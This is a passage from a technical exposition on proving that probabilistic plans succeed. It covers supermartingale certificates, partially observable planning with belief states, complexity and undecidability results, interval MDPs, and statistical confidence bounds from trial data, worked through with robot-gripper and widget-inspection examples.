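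so that V doesn't rise on average. The probability of ever reaching T from s is then at most V(s). A quantity with this property is called a *supermartingale*. The inequality is B(x) ≤ x again, with V in place of x, and the proof by repeated application of B carries over because it never used the number of states. In a continuous model, the average is an integral instead of a sum.

Take the walker from earlier, who steps one unit closer to home with probability 1/3 and one unit further away with probability 2/3, and replace home by the edge of a cliff. Let V(n) = (1/2)ⁿ at distance n. This is 1 at the edge, and from any other distance the average after one step is

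$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1} + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n+1} = \left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

so the inequality holds for all infinitely many distances at once. This proves that the walker falls with probability at most (1/2)ⁿ, which is the exact value found earlier.

This gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching something bad. To get a lower bound on the probability of success, we can bound the probability of entering a dead end and prove separately that every other run reaches the goal. We can prove the second part using another function, which serves as the ranking function, if it is never negative and its average falls by at least some fixed amount at each step until the run ends.

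Finding V is usually the hard part. Checking it is also harder than in a finite model, because a program has to prove the inequality for all states without going through them one by one. Some infinite models avoid this because a few equations describe them completely. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) covers machines with an unlimited stack, and the walker's distance can serve as the height of such a stack. The test for upper bounds also works on the earlier equation for the probability of ever getting one unit closer, h = 1/3 + (2/3)h². With a guess of 0.6, the right-hand side is about 0.573, which is below the guess, so h is at most 0.6.

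Recent work extends supermartingales from proving that a system avoids a set of states to proving requirements on infinite runs. Baier and colleagues describe two such methods from 2025. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy combine supermartingales for conditions such as "if requests keep coming, answers keep coming" with *stochastic invariants*, which are sets of states that the system leaves with at most a known probability. Their method is sound, and it is complete for several classes of systems, including finite ones. The method by Henzinger, Mallik, Sadeghi and Žikelić is sound but not complete, so a true claim may have no certificate of this kind. Neither method handles several requirements at once.

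### What the user still has to trust

A certificate that passes the verified checker rules out errors in the search for the probability, whether they come from bugs, bad stopping rules or rounding. Several other things could still be wrong:

- Storm builds the list of states from the user's description, and Chatterjee and colleagues haven't verified that step. Nor have they verified the export of the model and certificate or the code that reads the files. A bug there could lead to a valid certificate for a different model.
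- The goal states in the file may not be the ones the user meant. The checker has no way to detect a missing hazard or a formula with the wrong meaning.
- The checker depends on Isabelle, on the translation of the verified algorithm into Standard ML, and on the compiler and computer that run it. Many people use these for other purposes, so they are less likely to hide a serious error than a new model checker.
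- If the certificate is only for the highest probability, the robot may be running a policy that does worse.
- The checker treats every outcome probability as exact.

Errors in building the model are probably the easiest to reduce. A second program can build the list of states from the same description, and the user can compare the two lists. This comparison can't catch errors in the outcome probabilities, because both programs would copy the same numbers. If pickups actually lose the block with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01 and succeed with probability 0.94, the true success probability is about 0.979. The certificate for 0.98 would still pass the check, because the file it comes with contains the old numbers.

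## When the agent cannot see the state

The equations in the previous section give each state a value, and the agent takes the action that is best in its current state. A robot that can't tell whether its gripper is wet doesn't know which value to look up. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation after each action, and its policy can depend only on past actions and observations. An observation may carry little information about the state.

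A plan's success probability is still the total probability of the runs that meet the requirement. But the agent can no longer carry out every plan, and it becomes much harder to find out whether a good enough plan exists.

### The belief state

A *belief state* b gives, for each state s, the probability b(s) that the world is in s, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

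$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid a, s')\,\sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum is the probability that the action leads to s′. The factor in front of it is the probability of the observation in s′, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If the agent sees the whole state, the new belief gives one state probability 1. If it sees nothing, the observation is equally likely in every state, so it cancels out and leaves only the sum.

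Domshlak and Hoffmann (2007), in *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting*, study planning without observations. In their example, a robot and a block can each be at location 1 or 2. If both are at location 1, the robot can try to carry the block to location 2. It succeeds with probability 0.7, arrives without the block with probability 0.2, and stays where it is with probability 0.1. In any other state, trying to carry the block to location 2 has no effect. One attempt changes the belief as follows:

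| Robot at | Block at | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.521 |

The probability that the block is at location 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.791. The robot can then go back to location 1 without the block, which always works, and try again. This raises the probability to about 0.937, although the robot never finds out where the block is.

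The agent can base its decisions on the belief state instead of the full history, because two histories with the same belief state lead to the same predictions. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are belief states. However, even two underlying states allow infinitely many belief states, so solving one equation per state no longer works in general.

### Inspecting a widget

*A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 2013) describes C-BURIDAN, a planner from 1994 that extends BURIDAN with sensing and branches. In its example, a robot has to paint a widget, process it and notify its supervisor. Processing means shipping the widget if it is sound and rejecting it if it is flawed. The widget is flawed with probability 0.3, and painting works with probability 0.95. The plan must achieve the goal with probability at least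 0.8.

Without sensing, the best the robot can do is paint the widget, assume it is sound and ship it. With one coat of paint, this succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Further coats bring the probability closer to 0.7 but never above it.

The robot can't see flaws, but initially the flawed widgets are exactly those with a blemish, and the robot can inspect the widget for blemishes. If there is a blemish, the sensor reports "bad" with probability 0.9 and "ok" with probability 0.1. If there is none, it always reports "ok". A report of "bad" therefore proves that the widget is flawed. After a report of "ok", the probability of a flaw is

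$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.041$$

C-BURIDAN's plan is to inspect the widget, paint it, ship it if the report was "ok" and reject it otherwise, and then notify the supervisor. The plan fails if the sensor misses a blemish or the painting fails, so its success probability is

$$(1 - 0.3 \times 0.1) \times 0.95 = 0.9215$$

(The paper's introduction gives 0.97, which leaves out failures of painting.)

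The inspection has to come first because painting removes the blemish but not the flaw. If the robot paints first and then inspects, the success probability drops back to 0.665. What the agent can learn from an observation therefore depends on its earlier actions. Sensing can also have side effects. Another of Draper and colleagues' actions detects blemishes by taking a flash photograph, which drains the battery.

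With perfect knowledge of flaws and a single coat of paint, the plan would succeed with probability 0.95. A second inspection would raise the original plan's probability of success from 0.9215 to about 0.947, while a second coat of paint would instead raise it to about 0.968. The figure for two inspections assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor always misses certain kinds of blemish, a second inspection doesn't help with those.

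The comparison with 0.665 also depends on a rule missing from this version of the example. As Draper and colleagues describe the actions, shipping a flawed widget has no effect, and neither does rejecting one that the robot has already shipped. A robot could therefore paint, ship, reject and notify without sensing, and succeed with probability 0.95. Their 1993 technical report rules out this plan by making it an error to ship or reject a widget that the robot has already processed.

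### Being confident and being right

If the robot can see its gripper, the plan "pick up until you hold the block" succeeds almost surely. Suppose instead that it relies on a touch sensor, which always detects a held block but also reports one in 10% of readings when the gripper is empty. The gripper is wet, so each pickup works with probability 0.5, and the robot stops when the sensor reports a block. Each attempt ends with the robot stopping with the block (0.5), stopping without it (0.05) or trying again (0.45). The robot stops almost surely, but it holds the block with probability only

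$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.05} \approx 0.909$$

If it stops only after two positive readings in a row, and the errors are independent, this rises to about 0.990, though no finite number of readings brings it to 1.

If the robot only has to hold the block at some point, it can keep trying forever. It then succeeds almost surely, provided that extra pickups do no harm, but it never knows for certain that it has succeeded. With noisy sensors, the requirement therefore has to specify whether the agent must stop in a goal state.

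For agents with noisy sensors, Belle proposes calling a plan *epistemically correct* if, from every initial state the agent considers possible, the plan can stop with the agent knowing that the goal holds. The agent may be unable to become certain about the world, so the goal can be a condition on its beliefs, such as that it assigns some fact a high enough probability.

In one of Belle's examples, the robot has to become more than 80% confident that a tree is at most 5 units thick. It chops, and its confidence rises above 50%. A sensor reading of 5.5 brings it back below 50%, so the robot chops again. After readings of 4.5 and 3.9, its confidence is above 80% and it stops. The goal is then satisfied even if the tree is actually 6 units thick, because the goal concerns only the robot's belief.

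If the robot calculates its beliefs from the same model that the proof uses, high confidence does imply a high probability of being right. Suppose it stops only when its belief in the goal is at least c. Averaging over all the histories after which it stops gives

$$\Pr(\text{stops in a goal state}) \;\ge\; c \times \Pr(\text{stops})$$

In the terms used earlier, LGT is at least c × LTER. A robot that is 99% confident whenever it stops, but stops in only half of its runs, may have a success probability as low as 0.495.

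The converse does not hold. The widget plan succeeds with probability 0.9215, so it meets a threshold of 0.92. After a report of "bad", the robot can be 95% confident of success, but after "ok", which it receives in 73% of runs, it can be only about 91% confident. A user who requires the robot to end every run at least 92% confident therefore has to reject this plan.

Epistemic correctness also doesn't guarantee that the plan stops. Belle describes a robot that tries to pick up a saw, gets no feedback on whether it has the saw, and then chops at a tree. If it has the saw, the tree falls and the plan stops, but otherwise the tree stays up and the plan loops forever. The plan is epistemically correct because it has one suitable run, so the definition has the same weakness as the criterion ONE. Belle proves that without noise, every epistemically correct plan is correct in Levesque's sense.

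### Checking a plan and finding one

Once we fix a plan with finite memory, we can compute its success probability in much the same way whether or not the agent can see the state. The plan and the model together form a Markov chain whose states record both the state of the world and the current step of the plan, so the methods of the previous section apply. Finding a plan is harder because we have to search through all the plans the agent could carry out.

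In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk work out how hard each task is. They distinguish *flat* models, which list every state, from *compact* ones, which list facts instead and can be exponentially shorter. The complexity classes in their results build on P and NP. P contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those where each "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.

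- *PP* contains problems that amount to asking whether more than half of the possible runs of a fast randomised program end in "yes". A typical example is whether most assignments of true and false to the variables of a logical formula make it true.
- *NP^PP* contains problems in which a program guesses a short answer and then solves a PP problem to check it. A typical example is whether we can set some of a formula's variables so that most settings of the others make it true.
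- *PSPACE* contains everything that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. The problems below are complete for the classes shown:

| Kind of plan | Checking, compact model | Finding, compact model | Finding, flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | PP | NP^PP | NP |
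| Branches, no loops | PP | NP^PP | NP |
| Loops | PSPACE | PSPACE | NP |

Checking a plan in a flat model takes polynomial time for all three kinds. These results require a finite model, outcome probabilities without too many digits, and a plan no larger than the model's description. They concern the worst case, so an individual problem may be much easier.

The 1997 paper *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013) shows why checking even a trivial plan can be hard. Given any logical formula with n variables, consider a plan with two actions: the first sets all the variables at random, and the second leads to the goal if the formula is true. The plan's success probability is the fraction of the 2ⁿ settings that make the formula true, so comparing it with 1/2 answers the typical PP question. If the agent chooses the values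 of some variables itself, finding a good plan becomes the typical NP^PP question.

Plans with loops can run for exponentially many steps. In a compact model, repeating a single action can simulate any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, so checking such a plan is as hard as finding one. Plans that leave the order of some steps open are also harder to check. BURIDAN's task of finding the lowest success probability over all permitted orders is complete for coNP^PP, the counterpart of NP^PP in which "no" answers have short proofs.

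A plan for a compact model may therefore be short and correct without having a short proof. The certificates in the previous section contain a number for each state, so they can be exponentially longer than the model's description. Part of the difficulty comes from demanding an exact comparison with the threshold. We can estimate the success probability of a plan without loops by simulating it many times, but this gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

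Planners can still do well on problems in these classes. According to Domshlak and Hoffmann, earlier planners found plans of 15 to 20 steps in models with about 100 states, while their own program, Probabilistic-FF, found plans of 100 steps in models with billions of states. It encodes the whole action sequence as a logical formula instead of listing the states, then adds up the weights of the settings that make the formula true. In some transport problems, however, it had trouble detecting how many times the plan had to repeat an unreliable action early on to reach a high threshold at the end.

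### Why no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists

Littman and colleagues' results assume a limit on the plan's size. When plans can have any length, no algorithm can decide for every planning problem whether some plan has a success probability above the threshold, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*.

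They adapt the first section's theorem that the corresponding question about probabilistic finite automata is undecidable. Such an automaton amounts to a POMDP in which the agent always receives the same observation.

Rote (2024) gives three proofs of the theorem about automata in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable*. The argument below, for a threshold of "at least 1/2", shows how a small model can encode an unsolvable problem.

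In the *Post correspondence problem*, we have several kinds of tile, each with one word on its top half and one on its bottom half. We can use each kind as often as we like. The problem is to decide whether some row of tiles spells the same word along the top as along the bottom. For example, if tile A has 1 on top and 12 below, and tile B has 21 on top and 1 below, then the row A, B spells 121 along both the top and the bottom. No algorithm can solve the problem for every set of tiles.

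To turn this into a planning problem, let each action lay one tile. A finite model can't store words of any length, but it can encode them as probabilities. We write the words with the digits 1 and 2 and read them as decimals, so 121 becomes 0.121. A process with the states *undecided*, *yes* and *no* then ends in *yes* with exactly this probability. Each tile affects it only while it is undecided:

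- Tile A has the top word 1. It moves the process to *yes* with probability 0.1, leaves it undecided with probability 0.1, and otherwise moves it to *no*.
- Tile B has the top word 21. It moves the process to *yes* with probability 0.21, leaves it undecided with probability 0.01, and otherwise moves it to *no*.

After A and B, the probability of *yes* is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.121. In general, a word of m digits leaves the process undecided with probability 10⁻ᵐ.

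Let x be this probability for the top words and y the same for the bottom words. Before the first action, the model picks one of three tests at random, and the agent doesn't learn which. With probability 1/4, it runs two independent copies of the top process, and the plan succeeds unless both end in *yes*. With probability 1/4, it does the same with the bottom process. With probability 1/2, it runs one copy of each, and the plan succeeds if both end in *yes*. The success probability is

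$$\tfrac14(1 - x^2) + \tfrac14(1 - y^2) + \tfrac12 xy \;=\; \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 (x - y)^2$$

The plan's success probability is 1/2 if the top and bottom words are the same and less than 1/2 otherwise. If we count the empty plan as a failure, a plan with success probability at least 1/2 exists exactly when the tiles have a solution. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a plan exists would therefore solve the Post correspondence problem, which no algorithm can do.

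In this construction, wrong plans can come very close to the threshold. Laying only tile A gives a success probability of 0.4999. We might therefore hope that an approximate answer is always possible, but Madani and colleagues show that the approximate versions are undecidable too. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, describe one such result. Take any ε between 0 and 1/2, and suppose we know that either some plan succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε or every plan succeeds with probability at most ε. No algorithm can always tell which is the case. (Their text has "all words" in both cases, but then testing any single plan would answer the question.)

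The theorem rules out any general method that always halts with the right answer. It doesn't prevent us from checking a given plan or proving that a particular model has no good enough plan. As with BURIDAN, a systematic search through all lists of actions will find a good enough plan if one exists, but may otherwise run forever.

A program can compute the highest probability of success within 1 step, 2 steps and so on, and these lower bounds converge to the highest probability overall. No program can produce upper bounds that converge to it for every model, because such a program could solve the approximate problem, which is undecidable. Interval iteration provides such upper bounds when the agent can see the state.

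### Limiting the time, the goal or the memory

The simplest way to avoid undecidability is to set a deadline. The number of possible plans is then finite, although it can be enormous. With three actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan has to specify an action for each of 31 situations, so there are 3³¹ possible plans, or about 600 trillion.

Littman and colleagues list the problem as PSPACE-complete for a flat model with a deadline polynomial in the size of the model's description. For a compact model, it is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that may need an exponential amount of memory. If the plan must also be small, the complexity drops to NP for the flat model and NP^PP for the compact one. A small plan may be worse than the best one, but a user who needs a proof only has to find a plan that meets the threshold. Many requirements already include a deadline or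 a budget, so assuming a deadline is no extra restriction in those cases.

A program can also decide whether a list of actions succeeds with probability 1. It only needs to track the set of states the agent might be in, and a model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. The list succeeds if every state in the final set is a goal state. Chatterjee and Chmelík report that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

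They also study POMDPs in which every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the long-run average reward must be 1 with probability 1. Reaching a goal and staying there is the special case in which only the goal earns a reward. A program can decide in exponential time whether some policy with finite memory achieves this. The problem becomes undecidable if policies can have infinite memory, and also if the average only has to exceed some number below 1. These results help little with the widget or the touch sensor, where no plan that stops succeeds with probability 1.

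A third approach limits the agent's memory by using a *finite-state controller*, which has a fixed number of memory states. For each memory state and observation, the controller specifies an action and the next memory state. C-BURIDAN's plan can be written as a controller that stores the result of the inspection. The limit has to be a specific number, because whether a good controller exists is still undecidable if the controller can have any finite number of states.

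Treszkai and Belle's algorithm, PANDOR, finds a controller with at most N memory states whose success probability meets a given threshold, if one exists. It builds the controller one instruction at a time and follows the possible runs. Successful runs raise a lower bound on the success probability, while runs that fail or can never stop reduce an upper bound. PANDOR accepts the controller when the lower bound reaches the threshold. When the upper bound falls below the threshold, it rejects the controller and all its extensions, because the extensions would have the same failing runs.

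For the robot with the touch sensor, the first successful run gives a lower bound of 0.5. The run in which the robot stops without the block reduces the upper bound to 0.95. The remaining 0.45 leads back to the starting position with the same memory, so PANDOR adds up all the repetitions as a geometric series:

$$0.5\,(1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.45} \approx 0.909$$

The upper bound becomes 1 − 0.05/0.55, which is also about 0.909. PANDOR would therefore accept this controller for a threshold of 0.9 and reject it for 0.95. A simpler version that counts every repetition as a failure would reject it for 0.9 too. PANDOR also detects combinations of loops that never end, even if each loop on its own seems to have a way out.

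Treszkai and Belle prove that PANDOR is sound and complete for each number of memory states N, but if it finds no controller with two states, one with three may still work. The number of possible controllers also grows quickly with N. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor and back, with three possible observations and two moves. Counting the option to stop, there are 15,625 possible controllers with two memory states and about 40 million with three. PANDOR can reject many of them together, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

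If a search finds no suitable plan, an upper bound on the success probability may prove that none exists. An agent that sees the whole state can do anything an agent with poor sensors can, since it can ignore the extra information. The highest success probability in the fully observed MDP is therefore an upper bound for the POMDP, and the methods and certificates of the previous section can prove this bound. The success probability of any controller for the POMDP is a lower bound on the best achievable.

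If the robot has only one coat of paint, the upper bound for the widget is 0.95 and the lower bound is 0.9215. A threshold of 0.8 is attainable, but 0.96 is not, however often the robot inspects the widget. The bounds don't determine whether 0.94 is attainable, but the plan with two inspections shows that it is, since it succeeds with probability about 0.947. In other models the gap between the bounds may never close, and the user then has to lower the threshold, improve the sensors or accept not knowing yet whether the threshold is attainable.

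## When the probabilities are estimates

The certificates and bounds of the last two sections treat every outcome probability as exact. But the 0.95 probability of picking up the block with a dry gripper usually comes from counting successes, and another hundred attempts would probably give a slightly different figure. One way to deal with this is to replace each probability with a range that the data support, then prove that the plan meets the requirement for all values in those ranges.

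### The worst case within a range

An *interval MDP* has a lower and an upper bound for each outcome probability. It is the simplest common kind of *robust MDP*, a model with a whole set of possible outcome probabilities instead of one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game. The agent picks an action, and an opponent called *nature* then picks the probabilities from the permitted set that are worst for the agent. For the probability of reaching the goal, the Bellman equations become

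$$x_s = \max_{a}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, x_{s'}$$

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted probability distributions over the next state. For a fixed plan, the maximum disappears and only the minimum remains.

With intervals, the minimum is easy to find. We sort the possible next states from worst to best, give each its lower bound, and then assign the remaining probability in that order without exceeding any state's upper bound.

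Take the robot that keeps trying until it holds the block or knocks it out of reach. Suppose we know only that a pickup succeeds with probability between 0.92 and 0.97, leaves the block in place with probability between 0.02 and 0.06, and loses it with probability between 0.005 and 0.03. The lower bounds add up to 0.945, which leaves 0.055 to hand out. Losing the block is the worst outcome, so it gets 0.025 more and reaches its upper bound. The other 0.03 goes to leaving the block in place. The equation is then

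$$x = 0.92 + 0.05x$$

and its solution is about 0.968. Handing out the probability from the best state downwards gives about 0.995. The plan's success probability is therefore between 0.968 and 0.995 for every gripper whose probabilities lie in the ranges.

### Why the worst case can be too pessimistic

The minimum in the equation picks the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This gives the exact worst case only if the permitted set is *rectangular*, which means any permitted values for one state and action can occur with any permitted values for another. Interval MDPs have this property by definition, but in the real world the probabilities for different states and actions may depend on each other.

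Suppose a robot has to cross sand and then gravel, and nobody has measured its tyre pressure. Soft tyres help on sand and hurt on gravel. Each crossing succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and the two probabilities always add up to 1.6. In an interval MDP, each probability can take its worst value independently, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But no tyre pressure makes both crossings this unreliable, so the true worst case is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A user who requires a success probability of at least 0.6 would reject the plan because of the 0.49 bound, even though the plan meets the requirement at every possible pressure.

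Treating the actions separately can also hide a better plan. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions whose outcomes depend on the same unknown number x, which is between 0.1 and 0.9. One action has an expected reward of 100 − 50x, and the other 50 + 50x. Either expected reward can be as low as 55. But if the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected reward is 75 whatever x is. A rectangular analysis misses this because it lets x take a different worst-case value for each action.

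Despite this error, the worst case over the rectangular set is a valid lower bound, because the set contains every model that is really possible. Keeping track of the dependencies gives better bounds but takes more computing time. According to Suilen and colleagues, even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard when the dependencies can link any states, and *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the same trade-off. When only one quantity is unknown, as with the tyres, it is often easier to divide its range into small pieces, compute a lower bound for each, and report the lowest.

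### From trials to a guarantee

The ranges come from data. If an outcome occurs k times in n independent trials, *Hoeffding's inequality* bounds the chance that k/n is too high by c or more:

$$\Pr\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n} - c \,\ge\, p\right) \le e^{-2nc^2}$$

Here p is the true probability. Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable chance of error δ and solving for c gives

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

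so k/n − c is a lower bound on p with a chance of error of at most δ. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses this bound for the outcomes in an MDP.

The plan of drying the gripper and then picking up the block depends on four probabilities. By the union bound, all four lower bounds are correct with a chance of at least 95% if each has a chance of error of at most 0.05/4 = 0.0125. With 100 trials for each, c = √(ln 80/200) ≈ 0.148. With 10,000 trials it is a tenth of that. If the observed frequencies happen to equal the values used so far, the bounds are:

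| | Observed frequency | Lower bound, 100 trials each | Lower bound, 10,000 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper dry at the start | 0.70 | 0.552 | 0.685 |
| Drying a wet gripper works | 0.80 | 0.652 | 0.785 |
| Pickup with a dry gripper works | 0.95 | 0.802 | 0.935 |
| Pickup with a wet gripper works | 0.50 | 0.352 | 0.485 |

Raising any of the four can only help the robot, because a dry gripper works better than a wet one even at the lower bounds. The worst case therefore has all four at their lower bounds. With 100 trials each, the gripper is dry when the robot reaches for the block with probability

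$$0.552 + 0.448 \times 0.652 \approx 0.844$$

and the plan succeeds with probability

$$0.844 \times 0.802 + 0.156 \times 0.352 \approx 0.732$$

So we calculated the plan's success probability as 0.923, but can now guarantee only about 0.73. The data contain no evidence against the plan, but 400 trials are too few to show how good it is. With 10,000 trials each, the same calculation gives 0.932 and then about 0.905, which is above the threshold of 0.9.

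For this plan, the guarantee is 0.923 − 1.225c − 0.45c², which reaches 0.9 at about 6,300 trials of each kind. About three quarters of the drop below 0.923 comes from the pickup with a dry gripper, because nearly every run depends on it. Extra trials should therefore go to that pickup first, while the pickup with a wet gripper hardly affects the guarantee.

A better statistical method also reduces the number of trials needed. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, a probability near 0.5, so its bounds are looser than necessary for probabilities near 0 or 1. The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which *What Are the Odds* (2024) discusses as an alternative, uses the exact binomial distribution. For 95 successes in 100 trials, it gives a lower bound of about 0.877, compared with 0.802 from Hoeffding's inequality. Using it for all four probabilities raises the guarantee after 100 trials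 each from 0.73 to about 0.81, and 1,500 trials of each kind are enough to raise it above 0.9.

### Two probabilities in one claim

The result is "with 95% confidence, the plan succeeds with probability at least 0.905". The 0.905 is a lower bound on how often the plan works when the robot carries it out, while the 95% is the *confidence level*, which describes the method of collecting data. If many people repeated all 40,000 trials and did the same calculation, at least 95% of them would get a true bound. Each person's bound is either true or false, and running the plan more times doesn't make a false bound true.

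The success probability that the data support depends on the confidence level. From the 10,000 trials of each kind, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.905 at 95% confidence, but only 0.898 at 99.9%. When the model comes from data, a requirement must therefore specify a confidence level as well as a success probability. The user should choose that level before seeing which choice lets the plan pass.

A confidence level of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of the guarantees in use are true. Suppose a factory tests 100 types of gripper, all of them below the threshold. On average, up to five will pass anyway, and every guarantee the factory issues will be false. The share of guarantees that are true depends on how good the grippers were to begin with, which the confidence level doesn't measure.

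*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that the confidence level applies to the claim that the true MDP lies inside the interval MDP. If that claim is true, the bounds for all policies are correct at once. We can therefore use the same data to search for the best plan without lowering the confidence level.

### Testing the whole plan

We could also ignore the four probabilities, run the whole plan many times and count the successes. *Statistical model checking* does this with runs of a simulated model or of the real system. We estimate only one quantity, so with 95% confidence c = √(ln 20/2n). After 9,230 successes in 10,000 runs, the lower bound is about 0.911. At this success rate, about 2,830 runs are enough to raise the lower bound above 0.9, compared with about 25,000 separate trials in the Hoeffding calculation for the four probabilities.

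Testing the whole plan also depends less on the model. If drying the gripper makes the next pickup harder, whole runs include that effect, while separate trials of drying and picking up may miss it. The runs still have to be independent and typical of later use, and they need a deadline, because a run can't be counted as a success or a failure while the robot is still trying.

The main disadvantage is that the data apply to only one plan. If the user adds a second pickup, the count has to start again, whereas the four estimated probabilities can be reused. Someone who tests 20 plans and keeps the one with the best record also needs a union bound over all 20, or fresh runs for the winner. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) describes a way to use one set of data both to choose a policy and to test it. The method designs a policy from a few recorded examples and checks it on the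 rest. If the policy fails on any of them, the method adds one of the failures to the design examples and repeats the process until no failures remain. The guarantee is stronger when the policy needed fewer examples.

For large models, whole runs seem to be the better source of data. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two approaches on a robot navigation task in a grid. In the larger grid, the bounds from interval MDPs became much more conservative, while those from whole runs stayed about as close to the measured success rate as in the smaller one. The paper attributes this to interval MDPs having to divide the permitted chance of error among more transitions. That can't be the whole explanation, because going from four transitions to a million only doubles c if the number of trials per transition stays the same. The errors that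 add up over a longer run and the smaller amount of data for each transition probably matter more.

### When a record of runs refutes a guarantee

Suppose a plan has a guarantee of at least 0.9, and the robot then succeeds in only 80 of 100 runs. If the runs are independent and the true success probability is exactly 0.9, the chance of 80 or fewer successes is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{80} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{100-k} \approx 0.00198$$

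or about 1 in 505. If the true probability is higher than 0.9, such a record is even less likely. It is therefore reasonable to reject the guarantee, although 0.00198 is not the probability that the guarantee is true. With 85 successes the chance of doing that badly would have been about 0.07, which most people would consider too high to reject anything.

A single failure is almost no evidence against the claim that a plan succeeds with probability 0.9. Such a plan fails in one run out of ten on average, and its chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure is less than 1 in 30,000. A single failure is better evidence against a stronger guarantee. If a plan fails at most once in a million runs on average, the chance of a failure in the first hundred runs is at most 1 in 10,000. One failure is enough to refute the claim that every run reaches the goal within ten steps.

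When a record refutes a guarantee, we still have to find out which part was wrong. The original trials may have been among the unlucky 5%, the gripper may have worn out since, or the runs may not have been independent. If all 100 runs took place on one humid day, 80 successes may be normal for such days, even if the plan succeeds nine times in ten over the year.

A user who checks the record after every run and stops as soon as it looks bad will reject true guarantees more often than calculated for a fixed 100 runs. *Confidence sequences* are bounds that remain valid however often the user checks, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to MDPs.

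### Failures too rare to measure

If a plan fails with probability p, it succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n this is about e⁻³, or 0.05. After n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. After 300 such runs, the bound is 1%. Showing with the same confidence that an airbag fails at most once in a million times takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

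In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli work out what this means for aircraft. Suppose the software's probability of failure in ten hours must be at most 10⁻⁹. Software that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of a single copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough. From the records of six programs, they extrapolate that finding the last fault that has to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

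Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different calculation. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and has seen the system work for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it works for another t hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so there is an even chance that the next failure comes within another t₀ hours. An observer who wants an even chance of 10⁹ hours without failure needs to have seen 10⁹ already. One who starts with a strong belief in the system needs less, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief and not from the test. This doesn't make the requirement unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such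 failure in 30 years.

The limit depends on how long each test takes. Butler and Finelli's figure for the total testing time falls to 16 days for a system that has to respond only once a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that one fixed limit applies to all systems. They also noted that cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure.

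A probabilistic model seems to avoid the problem, because it can combine moderate probabilities into a very small one. Suppose a dry gripper misses the block 50 times in 1,000 trials. This shows with 95% confidence that a pickup fails with probability below 0.065. Those 1,000 trials then seem to be enough to show that a plan allowing six attempts fails with probability below 0.065⁶, which is less than one in ten million.

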